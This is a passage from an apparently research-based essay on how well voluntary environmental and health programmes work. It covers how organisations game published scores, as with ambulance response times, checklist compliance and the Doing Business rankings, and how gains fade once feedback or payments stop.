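Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the fall the programme caused. Coglianese and Nash (2016) summarise the main estimates in *Motivating Without Mandates*. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participation cut releases by about 28% in the first three years. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), a different Khanna, found that participants had made most of the reductions before the programme started. According to Innes and Sam (2008), Vidovic and Khanna also argued that the effect Khanna and Damon found disappears once the analysis allows for changes over time that affected everyone. Innes and Sam themselves found reductions mainly in 1991 and 1992.

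Two of the programme's 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out anyway under rules that followed from the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. When Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded those two, the programme's benefit in the chemical industry disappeared.

These choices can change the answer. Suppose a company released 100 tonnes of the listed chemicals in 1988, 75 tonnes in 1991 and 50 tonnes in 1995. Of the 25 tonnes it eliminated after 1991, 10 were solvents that a treaty would have forced it to give up anyway.

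| Assumption about 1995 without the programme | Releases without the programme | Reduction credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Releases stay at the 1988 level | 100 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Releases stay at the 1991 level | 75 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Only the banned solvents go | 65 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Releases keep falling at the 1988–1991 percentage rate | 51 tonnes | 1 tonne |

The company's releases are the same in every row, yet the programme's estimated effect ranges from 50 tonnes to almost nothing. The first assumption overstates the effect, because the programme cannot have caused reductions before it existed. The last may understate it, since companies often make the cheapest reductions first and would have slowed down without a new reason to continue.

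The true effect of 33/50 is probably well below the 50% target, and it could be zero. Even Khanna and Damon's estimate of 28% would make it unusually successful. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, published case studies in which the effects of voluntary energy and climate programmes ranged from zero to about 10%, and were typically about 5%.

### What Performance Track could not show

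The EPA later ran the National Environmental Performance Track, a programme for companies it considered environmental leaders. A factory that joined made several promises to go beyond what the law required. In return it received good publicity, some lighter rules and a low priority for routine inspections.

The EPA repeatedly claimed that Performance Track had reduced pollution and the use of natural resources. But it collected no data on trends at factories outside the programme, so it could not show what members would have done anyway, as Coglianese and Nash argue in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*. When they compared members with similar non-members, they found that the members, whom they call extroverts, were no more responsible but were keener on community outreach.

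The EPA's inspector general found that some of these supposed leaders had more violations and toxic releases than their sector average, and that many members had not kept their promises. The EPA closed the programme in 2009.

Performance Track could not have changed American industry much even if every member had improved. At its peak in 2008 it had about 575 members, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) sets out a framework for judging such schemes, which in its simplest form multiplies the number of participants by the average improvement the programme causes in each. If a programme makes 575 factories 5% cleaner, and there are 200,000 factories of similar size, total pollution falls by a little over 0.01%.

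Coglianese and Nash observe that programmes offering the greatest benefits tend to attract the fewest members, because governments attach demanding entry requirements to them. The 33/50 programme was easy to join and attracted many members, but the EPA failed when it tried to continue the programme with stricter conditions.

### How much the threat of regulation explains

Coglianese and Nash reviewed this research and concluded that voluntary programmes have small effects at best, and are most effective when communities press companies to improve and mandatory rules are a real possibility. King reached a similar view of industry's own schemes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He wrote that the effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government rules, and also seem to need impartial checks on their members.

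The 33/50 programme fits this account. Before launching it, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Companies in states where environmental groups had many members also made larger reductions, perhaps because they thought strict laws were more likely there.

In Germany, by contrast, the government was not threatening to regulate industry associations when they promised in 1995 to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% by 2005. Industry had met most of these commitments by 2000, which suggests that the targets were not very ambitious. In cement, the one sector with good enough historical data, fuel efficiency was improving at about the same rate as in the previous two decades. The associations set tougher goals after the government put pressure on them.

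This evidence rarely shows whether the threat of regulation makes voluntary programmes more effective or reduces pollution by itself while the programmes get the credit. A company that expects a law in 1995 may buy cleaner equipment in 1992, whether or not anyone offers it a voluntary programme. To separate the two effects, evaluators would need to compare companies that faced the same threat with and without a programme, and they have rarely had such companies to study.

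The case studies from Resources for the Future also suggest that stronger incentives improve results only slightly. Among the energy schemes, the British, Danish and Japanese programmes had the strongest incentives and the largest effects, but the differences were small. Incentives did much more to get companies to join. Nearly all eligible sites in Britain, about 12,000, took part in its climate agreements, which accompanied a tax on energy. In Denmark, energy-intensive companies could get back almost all of a green tax if they signed an agreement. They had to repay the money if they broke the agreement, so the Danish scheme had a formal sanction.

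#### A threat that everyone shares

The chemical industry created Responsible Care partly because it expected stricter regulation after Bhopal. That threat was not enough to make the programme work. Each company was one of many, like the hospital in the decision rule's example, so it had little reason to clean up just to prevent a law.

Some economists think a few companies might make the effort anyway. In a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson, enough companies cut their pollution to keep a scheme credible, even though others take advantage of them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such companies in the early version of their study and estimated that Responsible Care had significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of participating plants.

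American companies also have little reason to believe a regulatory agency that threatens them with new rules, because Congress keeps these agencies at a distance from policymaking (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2004, *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*). The 33/50 chemicals were an exception because the EPA already planned to regulate them under an existing law.

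Enforcement of existing laws may matter as much as the prospect of new ones. In research published in 2010, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with the law. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record to begin with. Threatening the worst companies into joining a voluntary scheme may therefore do little to reform them, since their promises may not last once the threat has passed.

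### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most favourable case for industry self-regulation. American electricity companies founded it after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country. The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

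INPO's methods are much more demanding than those of Responsible Care in its early years. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies inspect each plant. INPO rates the plants and shows the ratings to the companies' chief executives but not to the public. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face colleagues who know about it. As in Tuscany's health service, much of the pressure comes from people the managers will meet again.

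Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who discuss his findings, point to several advantages that nuclear power had over the chemical industry. It involved far fewer companies, and regulation limited economic competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close an unsafe plant, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

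INPO has twice made use of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's powers by giving it an assessment of a plant. The commission could then inspect the plant, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A poor rating can also raise a company's insurance costs. INPO cannot fine anyone, but a manager who ignored its inspectors could lose money and perhaps the right to operate. INPO is therefore good evidence that private inspection can work alongside sanctions, but poor evidence that it can work without them.

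It is also hard to say how much INPO improved nuclear safety. Rees's account of how the peer pressure worked is persuasive, but no study can compare INPO's members with similar American plants that never joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that concentrated industries tend to have this problem because nearly every company joins a scheme at the same time. American nuclear plants also had other reasons to become safer after Three Mile Island, including the commission's rules and the companies' fear of losing expensive reactors.

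### When no law is possible

Defenders of voluntary schemes can accept most of this and still argue that the comparison with regulation is unfair, because legislators may be deadlocked or may not yet know enough to write good rules. The alternative to a voluntary scheme is then nothing, and even a 5% improvement is worth having. Brouhle and colleagues found that more than a third of American voluntary environmental programmes dealt with global warming, where the political will for strict standards was lacking.

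Voluntary US climate programmes did not achieve much. In 2006 the EPA's 11 programmes for reducing greenhouse gases had about 2,900 members in total, and the agency's inspector general later concluded that too few companies were joining to achieve meaningful reductions. Studies of Climate Challenge, a programme for electricity companies, found no difference between the emissions reductions of participants and non-participants. In the Department of Energy's voluntary register of greenhouse gases, participants chose which reductions to report while their total emissions rose.

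Responsible Care is another test, because at first it went well beyond the law. Laws and regulations covered only 13% of its activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. Membership seems to have reduced accidents, but members did not cut their pollution faster than similar companies outside the programme.

The reply is least convincing where government is weak. Mexican regulators tried a voluntary programme for tanneries because they lacked the means to enforce mandatory rules. It failed for much the same reasons, because neither officials nor the public could put enough pressure on the tanneries. Chile had more success with agreements that included deadlines, monitoring and penalties, and researchers attribute this partly to its relatively strong environmental regulation.

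Voluntary schemes are more likely to work when the changes they ask for are cheap and people mainly lack information. In California, energy companies encouraged households to maintain their appliances and unplug spare refrigerators. At least two of the three programmes researchers examined cut energy use by several per cent without financial incentives. Britain's voluntary targets for salt in food asked companies for changes they could make gradually.

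A voluntary scheme can cost money even if it achieves little. The EPA spent about $352 million on its voluntary programmes in 2006. Some critics also worry that such programmes let politicians claim to be dealing with a problem while putting off a law that would do more, though nobody has measured how often this happens. If a voluntary scheme delays an effective law by several years, a 5% improvement in the meantime may not make up for the delay.

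## When scores rise and performance does not

A weak voluntary scheme is most likely to delay a better law when its published scores are rising, so lawmakers need to know whether performance is improving too. Gaming means raising a score without improving the performance it is supposed to measure. An organisation can do this by altering its data, neglecting work that nobody measures, choosing easier cases, or adopting a procedure only on paper. Altering the data is dishonest, but people who do the other three may think they are doing what the scheme asked.

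### Ambulances and the eight-minute line

Between 2002 and 2005, each English ambulance service's star rating depended heavily on how often it reached "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, found that staff at one service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. It then examined the records of every service in England.

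The inspectors counted how many calls each service had recorded at each response time. In honest records, the number should fall unevenly as times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes, because nothing about traffic or distance changes at that point. In some services, calls piled up just before eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. To test such a drop, the inspectors used the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 to predict how many there should be between 8:01 and 9:00. If they predicted 200 calls and the service had recorded 90, for example, staff had probably changed many of the missing 110 to times within eight minutes.

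A spike at eight minutes could have an innocent explanation. One service had a spike at every whole minute because staff had rounded many of the times they entered by hand.

According to Bevan and Hamblin, about a third of services had made these "corrections". Even the largest would have improved a service's performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999, so much of the gain was probably real. However, this comparison could not rule out manipulation of which calls counted as category A. Services decided this themselves, and the proportion of calls they put in the category varied fivefold. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

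The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2007 auditors reported that control-room staff in Wiltshire had changed nearly 600 category A response times between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

### Calls that counted for less

The ambulance figures also show what can happen to work that counts little or not at all towards a rating. Services had 14 minutes in towns and 19 in the country to reach category B and C calls, which were less urgent but included some serious ones. This target had much less weight in the star ratings, and for part of the last year it did not count at all.

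| Standard | Weight in the ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | High | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Low, then changed in the last year | 13 of 32 | 7 of 31 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |

The second row is an imperfect comparison because the figures for the last six months cover only category B. Rising demand may also explain some of the decline. Still, the large improvement was limited to the calls that mattered most for the rating. Putting those calls first may have been sensible, but someone who saw only the category A figures would have thought the whole service was getting faster.

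A target can also shift a problem onto another organisation. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target for emergency departments. This improved the hospitals' scores but kept the ambulances from answering other calls.

### Easier cases

New York's heart surgeons improved their published death rates partly by turning away very sick patients. An organisation can also improve its score by treating difficult cases but leaving them out of the calculation. Fertility clinics can do this through the denominator they choose for their advertised success rates.

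Suppose a fertility clinic starts 100 treatment cycles. Doctors transfer an embryo to the womb in 80 of them, and 24 lead to a live birth. The clinic can truthfully advertise a success rate of 24% per cycle started or 30% per transfer. The higher figure leaves out the 20 cycles that failed before a transfer.

*Direct-to-consumer advertising of success rates for medically assisted reproduction*, a review of clinics' websites, found nine different ways of presenting live births. Of the websites, 42% gave births per cycle started and 21% gave births per transfer, while about half the clinics gave no live birth rate. Patients could not easily compare clinics, and clinics were free to choose the most flattering figure, though these findings do not prove that they did.

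### Ontario's surgical checklist

In 2009 a World Health Organization study reported that a 19-item safety checklist for surgical teams had cut deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario then told its hospitals to start publishing in July 2010 how often they used such a checklist. Hospitals counted their own use, and often an operating-room nurse decided whether a team had completed the list.

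Reported compliance with surgical safety checklists in Ontario was 92% between April and June 2010 and at least 98% after that. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate fell only from 3.86% to 3.82%.

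One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial to accompany the study, which The Hospitalist summarised in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A set of letters followed in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Robblee, Weiser and colleagues, 2014), one of which took up Leape's point about diligence. Four of the correspondents had co-written the original 2009 study.

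Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor adherence might explain their result. They cited a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist became mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. But they suggested that the checklist might never have worked as well as earlier studies implied. Those studies had compared hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, without randomisation, and staff may have performed better because they knew researchers were watching.

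The Ontario figures cannot show which explanation is right. They are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so a modest benefit is possible, but a halving of deaths is very unlikely. Either way, patients could learn almost nothing from a 98% compliance rate about whether surgery had become safer.

### Pressure on the scorer

Organisations can also put pressure on whoever calculates the scores. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Countries couldn't be fined for a poor rank, but governments still complained about their ranks.

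The draft of *Doing Business 2018* put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had repeatedly told the World Bank that the ranking did not reflect their reforms, and the bank was negotiating with member countries, including China, to increase its capital. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers whom the bank had hired to investigate, described what happened next in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

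Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the ranking team to try adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for another solution. A small group of managers then looked for judgements they could justify changing without much damage to the rest of the report. They changed three data points, and China returned to 78th.

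The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her own role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*.

The World Bank had another conflict of interest, because it sold governments advice on the reforms that the report measured. Higher scores made the advice look effective. Machen and colleagues also found that staff had gone along with changes they knew were wrong because they feared for their jobs. The bank paused the report after staff raised concerns in 2020, and later discontinued it.

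China's regulations had improved, but its rank originally fell because those of similarly ranked countries had improved more. In any ranking, some members will get bad news however well everyone does, which gives them a reason to dispute the figures.

### Moving up by luck

A rank can also change by chance, when nobody has cheated or improved. Imagine ten hospitals that each perform 200 operations a year, with the same 20% risk of complications. Each should expect 40 complications, but chance will often move the number by about six in either direction. In a typical year, the luckiest hospital might have 31 complications (15.5%) and the unluckiest 49 (24.5%). A newspaper could rank them from best to worst, although they are all equally good. The hospital at the top would have only a one-in-ten chance of coming top again the next year.

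Real figures are harder to interpret because luck and performance can change together. *In Vitro fertilization (IVF) treatments in Maccabi Healthcare Services 2007-2014* gives yearly results for fertility centres. At one centre, 37 of 170 treatments (21.8%) led to a live birth in 2011 and 28 of 189 (14.8%) in 2012, and it dropped from third to seventh of 11 centres. Even if its performance had not changed, a difference that large would occur about 9% of the time, so about one of the 11 centres could be expected to have such a swing every year. The centre's rate fell again in 2013, to 11.4%, which makes a real decline more likely, but the first fall alone was not enough to be confident of one.

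Statisticians can partly adjust for luck. *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* did so for 13 clinics. The top clinic had an adjusted rank of 1.4, while the clinics in eighth, ninth and tenth place had adjusted ranks of 8.5, 8.7 and 9.4. Those last three ranks are so close that they would give a patient little reason to choose one of the three clinics over another.

England's hospital league tables have the same problem. HSJ's *38 trusts move league table segment* reported that few of the 38 trusts that changed segment in one quarter had a significant change in score. A trust near a boundary could cross it after a tiny change, or because other trusts had moved. Excluding changes due to the rule on deficits, NHS England counted 34 moves in the following quarter and 48 in the quarter after that. Such boundaries also make gaming more tempting, because a small adjustment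 to the data can move a trust into a better segment.

### Do lower stakes make people more honest?

The hypothetical hospital with poor maternity care could protect its reputation by spending £400,000 on better care or, as long as nobody found out, £20,000 on recording complications differently. Keeping the results private would remove its reason to fake the figures, but also most of its reason to improve the care.

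Sanctions probably strengthen the temptation to game results. The Wiltshire auditors blamed a culture in which managers' jobs depended on hitting targets. But the temptation remains without sanctions if the results are public. Countries in *Doing Business* faced no penalty for a low rank, and New York's surgeons had reputations to protect whether or not anyone cut their pay. Voluntary benchmarks that name their members will probably be gamed to some extent too.

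Bevan and Hamblin argue that if a system gives nobody a reason to game it, people are unlikely to take it seriously. Scotland's reports on hospital outcomes, which began in 1984, are an example. Their publishers deliberately avoided a league table and did not want to damage reputations. Hospital staff rarely used the reports, though this was partly because they distrusted the data and found the reports hard to interpret.

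Confidential measurement can still put managers under pressure if the right people see the results. The American nuclear industry's private ratings do this, and plant managers have fewer opportunities to inflate them because visiting inspectors make the assessments. It is unclear how much confidentiality discourages cheating. The Wisconsin experiment compared public with private reports, but it measured hospitals' efforts and results, not cheating.

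### What makes gaming harder

Schemes that measure a procedure should also measure the outcome it is supposed to improve. Without the death rates, Ontario's checklist would have looked like a great success. For ambulances, Bevan and Hamblin suggest counting how many patients' hearts start beating again after a cardiac arrest. If recorded response times got much better and this number didn't, someone should check whether the times were recorded accurately.

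One drawback of measuring outcomes is that serious ones are often rare. The typical Ontario hospital carried out about 630 operations in three months, so at a death rate of 0.65% it would expect about four deaths, and one more or one fewer would change its rate by a quarter. Death rates would therefore have been a poor way to rank the hospitals, although they were a good test of the whole programme.

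It also helps if outsiders collect the data, as the researchers' nurses did in Ontario's trial of heart-care report cards. Where that costs too much, auditors can check a sample or look for suspicious patterns, as the ambulance inspectors did. Auditors also need to return and check again, as the Wiltshire case shows.

The people who produce the scores need checking too. Machen and colleagues recommended that *Doing Business* have written procedures and regular outside audits, and that its team keep the rankings to itself until they were final. They also suggested letting outside researchers see the underlying data. Managers thought they could defend the changes to China's score, so an auditor might not have objected to each one, but a record of who had asked for the changes, and when, would have been hard to explain.

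Changing the measures from time to time could make it riskier to neglect whatever isn't currently measured. The case for this is mostly theoretical, and none of these schemes tested it. Changes can also be a way to cheat. In the 2020 edition of *Doing Business*, a director brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, although he maintained that it made the report more accurate. Frequent changes also make it hard to tell whether anyone is improving. The Health Foundation, a British charity, concluded in November 2026 that the NHS league tables needed to be simpler and more consistent, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Snakes and ladders* (2026). A scheme could keep a few measures the same every year and draw the others at random from a published list, after the year's work is finished but before anyone has seen the results.

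## How gains fade, and what makes them last

Even real, honestly reported gains can decay, meaning that a scheme loses them, or loses participants, after attention, support or incentives weaken. Members may return to old habits. They may also leave, as many American health plans did after poor scores. Or the people in charge may loosen the standard, as some AI developers have done with their pledges to pause risky work.

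The published average can stay the same while performance gets worse. Suppose five clinics agree to publish the share of patients they treat within 30 days, and each clinic's share then falls by five points a year. In the second year, the two slowest clinics stop publishing, which removes the lowest scores from the average. In the third, the organisers extend the limit to 40 days, which adds five points to every clinic's score and offsets that year's fall.

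| Year | Treated within 30 days at A, B, C, D, E | Who publishes | Time limit | Published average | Average of all five within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 85%, 80%, 75%, 70% | All five | 30 days | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 85%, 80%, 75%, 70%, 65% | A, B, C | 30 days | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 80%, 75%, 70%, 65%, 60% | A, B, C | 40 days | 80% | 70% |

The organisers could truthfully announce that the average had held at 80% for three years. Someone who followed clinic A alone would see its score drop from 90% to 85% in the second year and stay there in the third. They would need A's results under the old 30-day limit to notice the third year's decline, and data from outside the scheme to notice what was happening at D and E.

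### Antibiotics for colds

An American trial of antibiotic prescribing shows what can happen when clinicians stop receiving comparisons with their peers. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied prescribing for illnesses such as colds, bronchitis and flu, for which antibiotics rarely help. They recruited 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and taught all of them the prescribing guidelines. They randomly assigned the practices to one or more of three interventions, or to none, for 18 months.

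None of the three interventions carried a penalty. In "suggested alternatives", electronic health record software proposed treatments other than antibiotics. In "accountable justification", the software prompted clinicians to write down why they were prescribing an antibiotic. In "peer comparison", clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions with those of the best performers.

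Linder and his co-authors followed the same clinicians for another year after the interventions stopped. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports the results. The follow-up's figure for prescribing at the end of the trial is about a percentage point higher than the original report's, so the table shows both.

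| Group | Start of trial | End of trial | Extra fall compared with no intervention | Start of follow-up | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points | 4.8% | 6.3% |

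Unnecessary prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even among clinicians who received only the initial teaching. The peer-comparison emails therefore account for about 5 of the 16 points by which it fell in that group. The extra falls for peer comparison and accountable justification were statistically significant, but the one for suggested alternatives was not. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) put the benefit of the two successful interventions at one unnecessary prescription avoided for every eight patients, which is about right if their effects are added together. The emails alone would have prevented about one for every 19 patients.

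After the interventions ended, prescribing rose in all three intervention groups but kept falling in the control group. A year later, only the peer-comparison group was still doing significantly better than the control group. Linder and his co-authors suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the software stopped prompting them, whereas those who had received the peer-comparison emails may have come to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor.

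The emails' effect had probably shrunk a great deal, which would weaken this explanation. The peer-comparison group was 9.4 points ahead of the no-intervention group when the emails stopped and 5.5 points ahead a year later, but it had been 4.2 points ahead before the trial began. Subtracting that head start leaves an advantage of 5.2 points when the emails stopped and only 1.3 points a year later. By the same calculation, suggested alternatives had an advantage of 1.0 point a year later and accountable justification 0.7. This calculation is rough because, unlike the follow-up's statistical model, it doesn't account for some practices receiving several interventions. Still, it suggests that the three effects differed little in how long they lasted.

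More than half of the emails' lost advantage came from the other clinicians catching up, and the rest from relapse. An organiser who looked only at the peer-comparison group would have seen a 1.5-point rise and concluded that most of the gain had survived.

Debra Goff, an infectious-disease specialist who was not involved in the study, told CIDRAP that the emails' effect probably lasted because doctors are competitive and "public shaming works". But the emails went to individual clinicians, so any shame was mostly private. The clinicians had also volunteered, so the trial is closer to a voluntary benchmark but a poor guide to how reluctant doctors would behave.

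#### Other feedback that stopped

The share of gains that other programmes have kept ranges from none to more than half. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* (2024) followed 29 practices that had received an educational session and comparisons with their peers. The practices prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for respiratory illness before the programme and 23.0% during it. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, the rate was 28.9%, so about half of the improvement had been lost.

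In rural China, researchers trained doctors, gave them guidelines and held monthly meetings to review their prescriptions for children with colds and similar infections. *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* reports the results from 14 clinics and hospitals. Where doctors took part, the share of these prescriptions that contained antibiotics fell from 84% to 37% in six months, then rose to 54% over the next year, so about three-fifths of the reduction remained. In the comparison group, the share stayed between 75% and 77% throughout.

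A programme in 18 American children's practices did much worse. During a year of feedback, doctors prescribed fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria and which doctors try to save for infections that need them. HealthDay reports that within 18 months of the feedback ending, these drugs' share of prescriptions rose from 16.7% to 27.9%, higher than before the programme began.

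The reasons the results differ so much are unclear. Besides giving feedback, the Chinese programme trained doctors to talk to parents and gave parents educational material, but no trial tested whether these additions made its effects last longer. *Sustainability of healthcare professionals’ adherence to clinical practice guidelines in primary care*, a 2022 review, also found mixed results. In one trial it reviewed, unnecessary tests and prescriptions had risen by 20% nine months after a feedback meeting, compared with 66% in the control group. The feedback seems to have slowed the deterioration without producing an improvement.

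### When the money stops

Larger studies have followed clinics after payments for good results ended. They did not test the removal of a voluntary benchmark, which could have a larger or smaller effect. Payment can weaken people's own reasons for doing a task, so care might fall further when payment ends than when a benchmark ends. But the decline might be smaller if a clinic used the money to hire staff or buy software that continues to help afterwards.

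Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer with its own clinics, paid its facilities in northern California, rather than individual doctors, for reaching clinical targets. *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators* (Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues, 2010) examined two kinds of screening at 35 of these facilities.

While Kaiser paid its facilities for eye checks, the share of people with diabetes who had one rose from 84.9% in 1999 to 88.1% in 2003. Four years after the payments ended, it was 80.5%. Cervical cancer screening rose from 77.4% to 78.0% during two years of payment, then fell to 74.3% over five years without it. Both rates ended up lower than in the first year of payment. When Kaiser restored the payment for cervical screening in 2006, the rate began to rise again. This makes it more likely that the payments mattered, although there were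 no unpaid facilities for comparison.

#### British general practice

In 2004 the NHS began paying general practices (family doctors' surgeries) for meeting many targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. It stopped paying for some of them in 2014. Minchin and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, used the records of 2,819 English practices to compare 12 measures for which payments ended with six for which they continued.

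All 12 measures fell in the first year, while the other six changed little. Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell most, by 62.3 percentage points. Much of that drop may be in record-keeping, because a doctor who is no longer paid to record a conversation about exercise may still have the conversation. Laboratory results are better evidence of changes in care, since they enter the record automatically. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 percentage points, so some patients were probably receiving less care. Three years later, all 12 measures were still down, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

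The earlier *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) found almost no decay in eight measures that the same scheme had dropped in 2006 and 2011. Blood pressure checks for patients with heart disease, diabetes or stroke stayed at 92% to 94% after payment for them ended. But practices were still paid for keeping these patients' blood pressure under control, and they had to check it to show that it was. All eight measures remained partly or indirectly linked to payment, so the study is weak evidence that habits survive once all incentives end.

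More recent research suggests that the gains fade. Scotland ended the payments while England continued them, and *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (2023) found that Scottish performance fell relative to England's, with losses still visible after three years. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (2024) found that uptake of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks among people with serious mental illness changed as soon as the NHS removed the payments, and changed again when it brought them back. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (2025), a review, found that the gains from introducing payments had faded by three years, and that the losses after withdrawal were often as large as those gains or larger.

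Practices will also leave a payment scheme if leaving costs them nothing. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, local health commissioners let practices leave the national scheme without losing money, and 29 of 36 did so (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024, *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*). They moved to a local scheme that also paid them and was meant to encourage care for the whole person, so they had not necessarily lost interest in quality. But anyone who used the national figures to judge care in Tower Hamlets then had much less information.

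### Salt and the Responsibility Deal

Britain's attempt to reduce salt in food is closer to a voluntary benchmark for industry, and it shows what may happen when the standard itself is loosened. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, an independent government body, set out to cut average salt consumption from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* (2015), the agency consulted manufacturers and then published targets in 2006 for 85 types of food. It tracked the salt in processed foods with a database and measured people's salt intake with urine surveys. Between 2004 and 2011, salt fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and by 25% in sweet biscuits.

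Companies took part voluntarily, but under a serious threat of regulation, as ministers repeatedly warned that they would make the targets compulsory if companies didn't comply. The programme was not always strict, though, and the agency later extended the deadline for its 2010 targets to 2012.

In 2011 the government moved salt reduction into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a voluntary partnership with the food industry. Companies signed pledges and kept the existing targets for 2012, but after that they set the targets themselves. They also reported their own progress to the Department of Health each year, and for some pledges a written update was enough.

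Anthony Laverty and his co-authors estimated the effect in a 2019 study. Between 2003 and 2010, daily salt intake in England fell by 0.20 grams a year among men and 0.12 among women. From 2011 to 2014, it fell by only 0.11 and 0.07 grams a year. Using a computer model of the population, the researchers estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 of stomach cancer by 2018.

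Those figures depend on how salt intake would have changed without the deal. The main estimate assumes it would have kept falling at the old rate, but the decline might have slowed anyway, because manufacturers had already made the easiest changes and many people dislike unsalted food. When the researchers assumed a gradual slowdown, their estimate of extra heart disease and stroke cases fell to 6,100. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake* (2019), Alun Hughes of University College London called the assumption of a steady decline plausible but "impossible to verify". Tom Sanders of King's College London thought the estimated health effects were extraordinarily large for such a small change in diet.

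The data were also limited. Each survey tested different people, and the main analysis had no comparison country and only two surveys from after the switch to the Responsibility Deal, one of them from 2011, the year it began. On the other hand, food companies probably continued for a while with changes planned under the old programme, which would make the deal look better than it was. The evidence that progress slowed is fairly good, but the evidence that the deal caused the slowdown is weaker. Even if it did, several things changed together, including who set the targets, who checked them and whether ministers were threatening a law, so it is unclear which mattered most.

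The standard later lapsed altogether. Graham MacGregor, a professor of cardiovascular medicine, complained to the Science Media Centre in 2019 that the last targets had expired at the end of 2017 and nothing had replaced them. The government then set new targets for 2024. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*, a modelling study from January 2026, estimates how the new targets could affect people's health but does not assess whether companies have met them. It also cites a fall in salt intake of only 1.0 gram a day between 2000 and 2018. At the rates Laverty and his co-authors found before 2011, intake would have fallen by about that much by 2010. The studies may have measured intake differently, but together they suggest that little or none of the later progress lasted.

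### What keeps a gain in place

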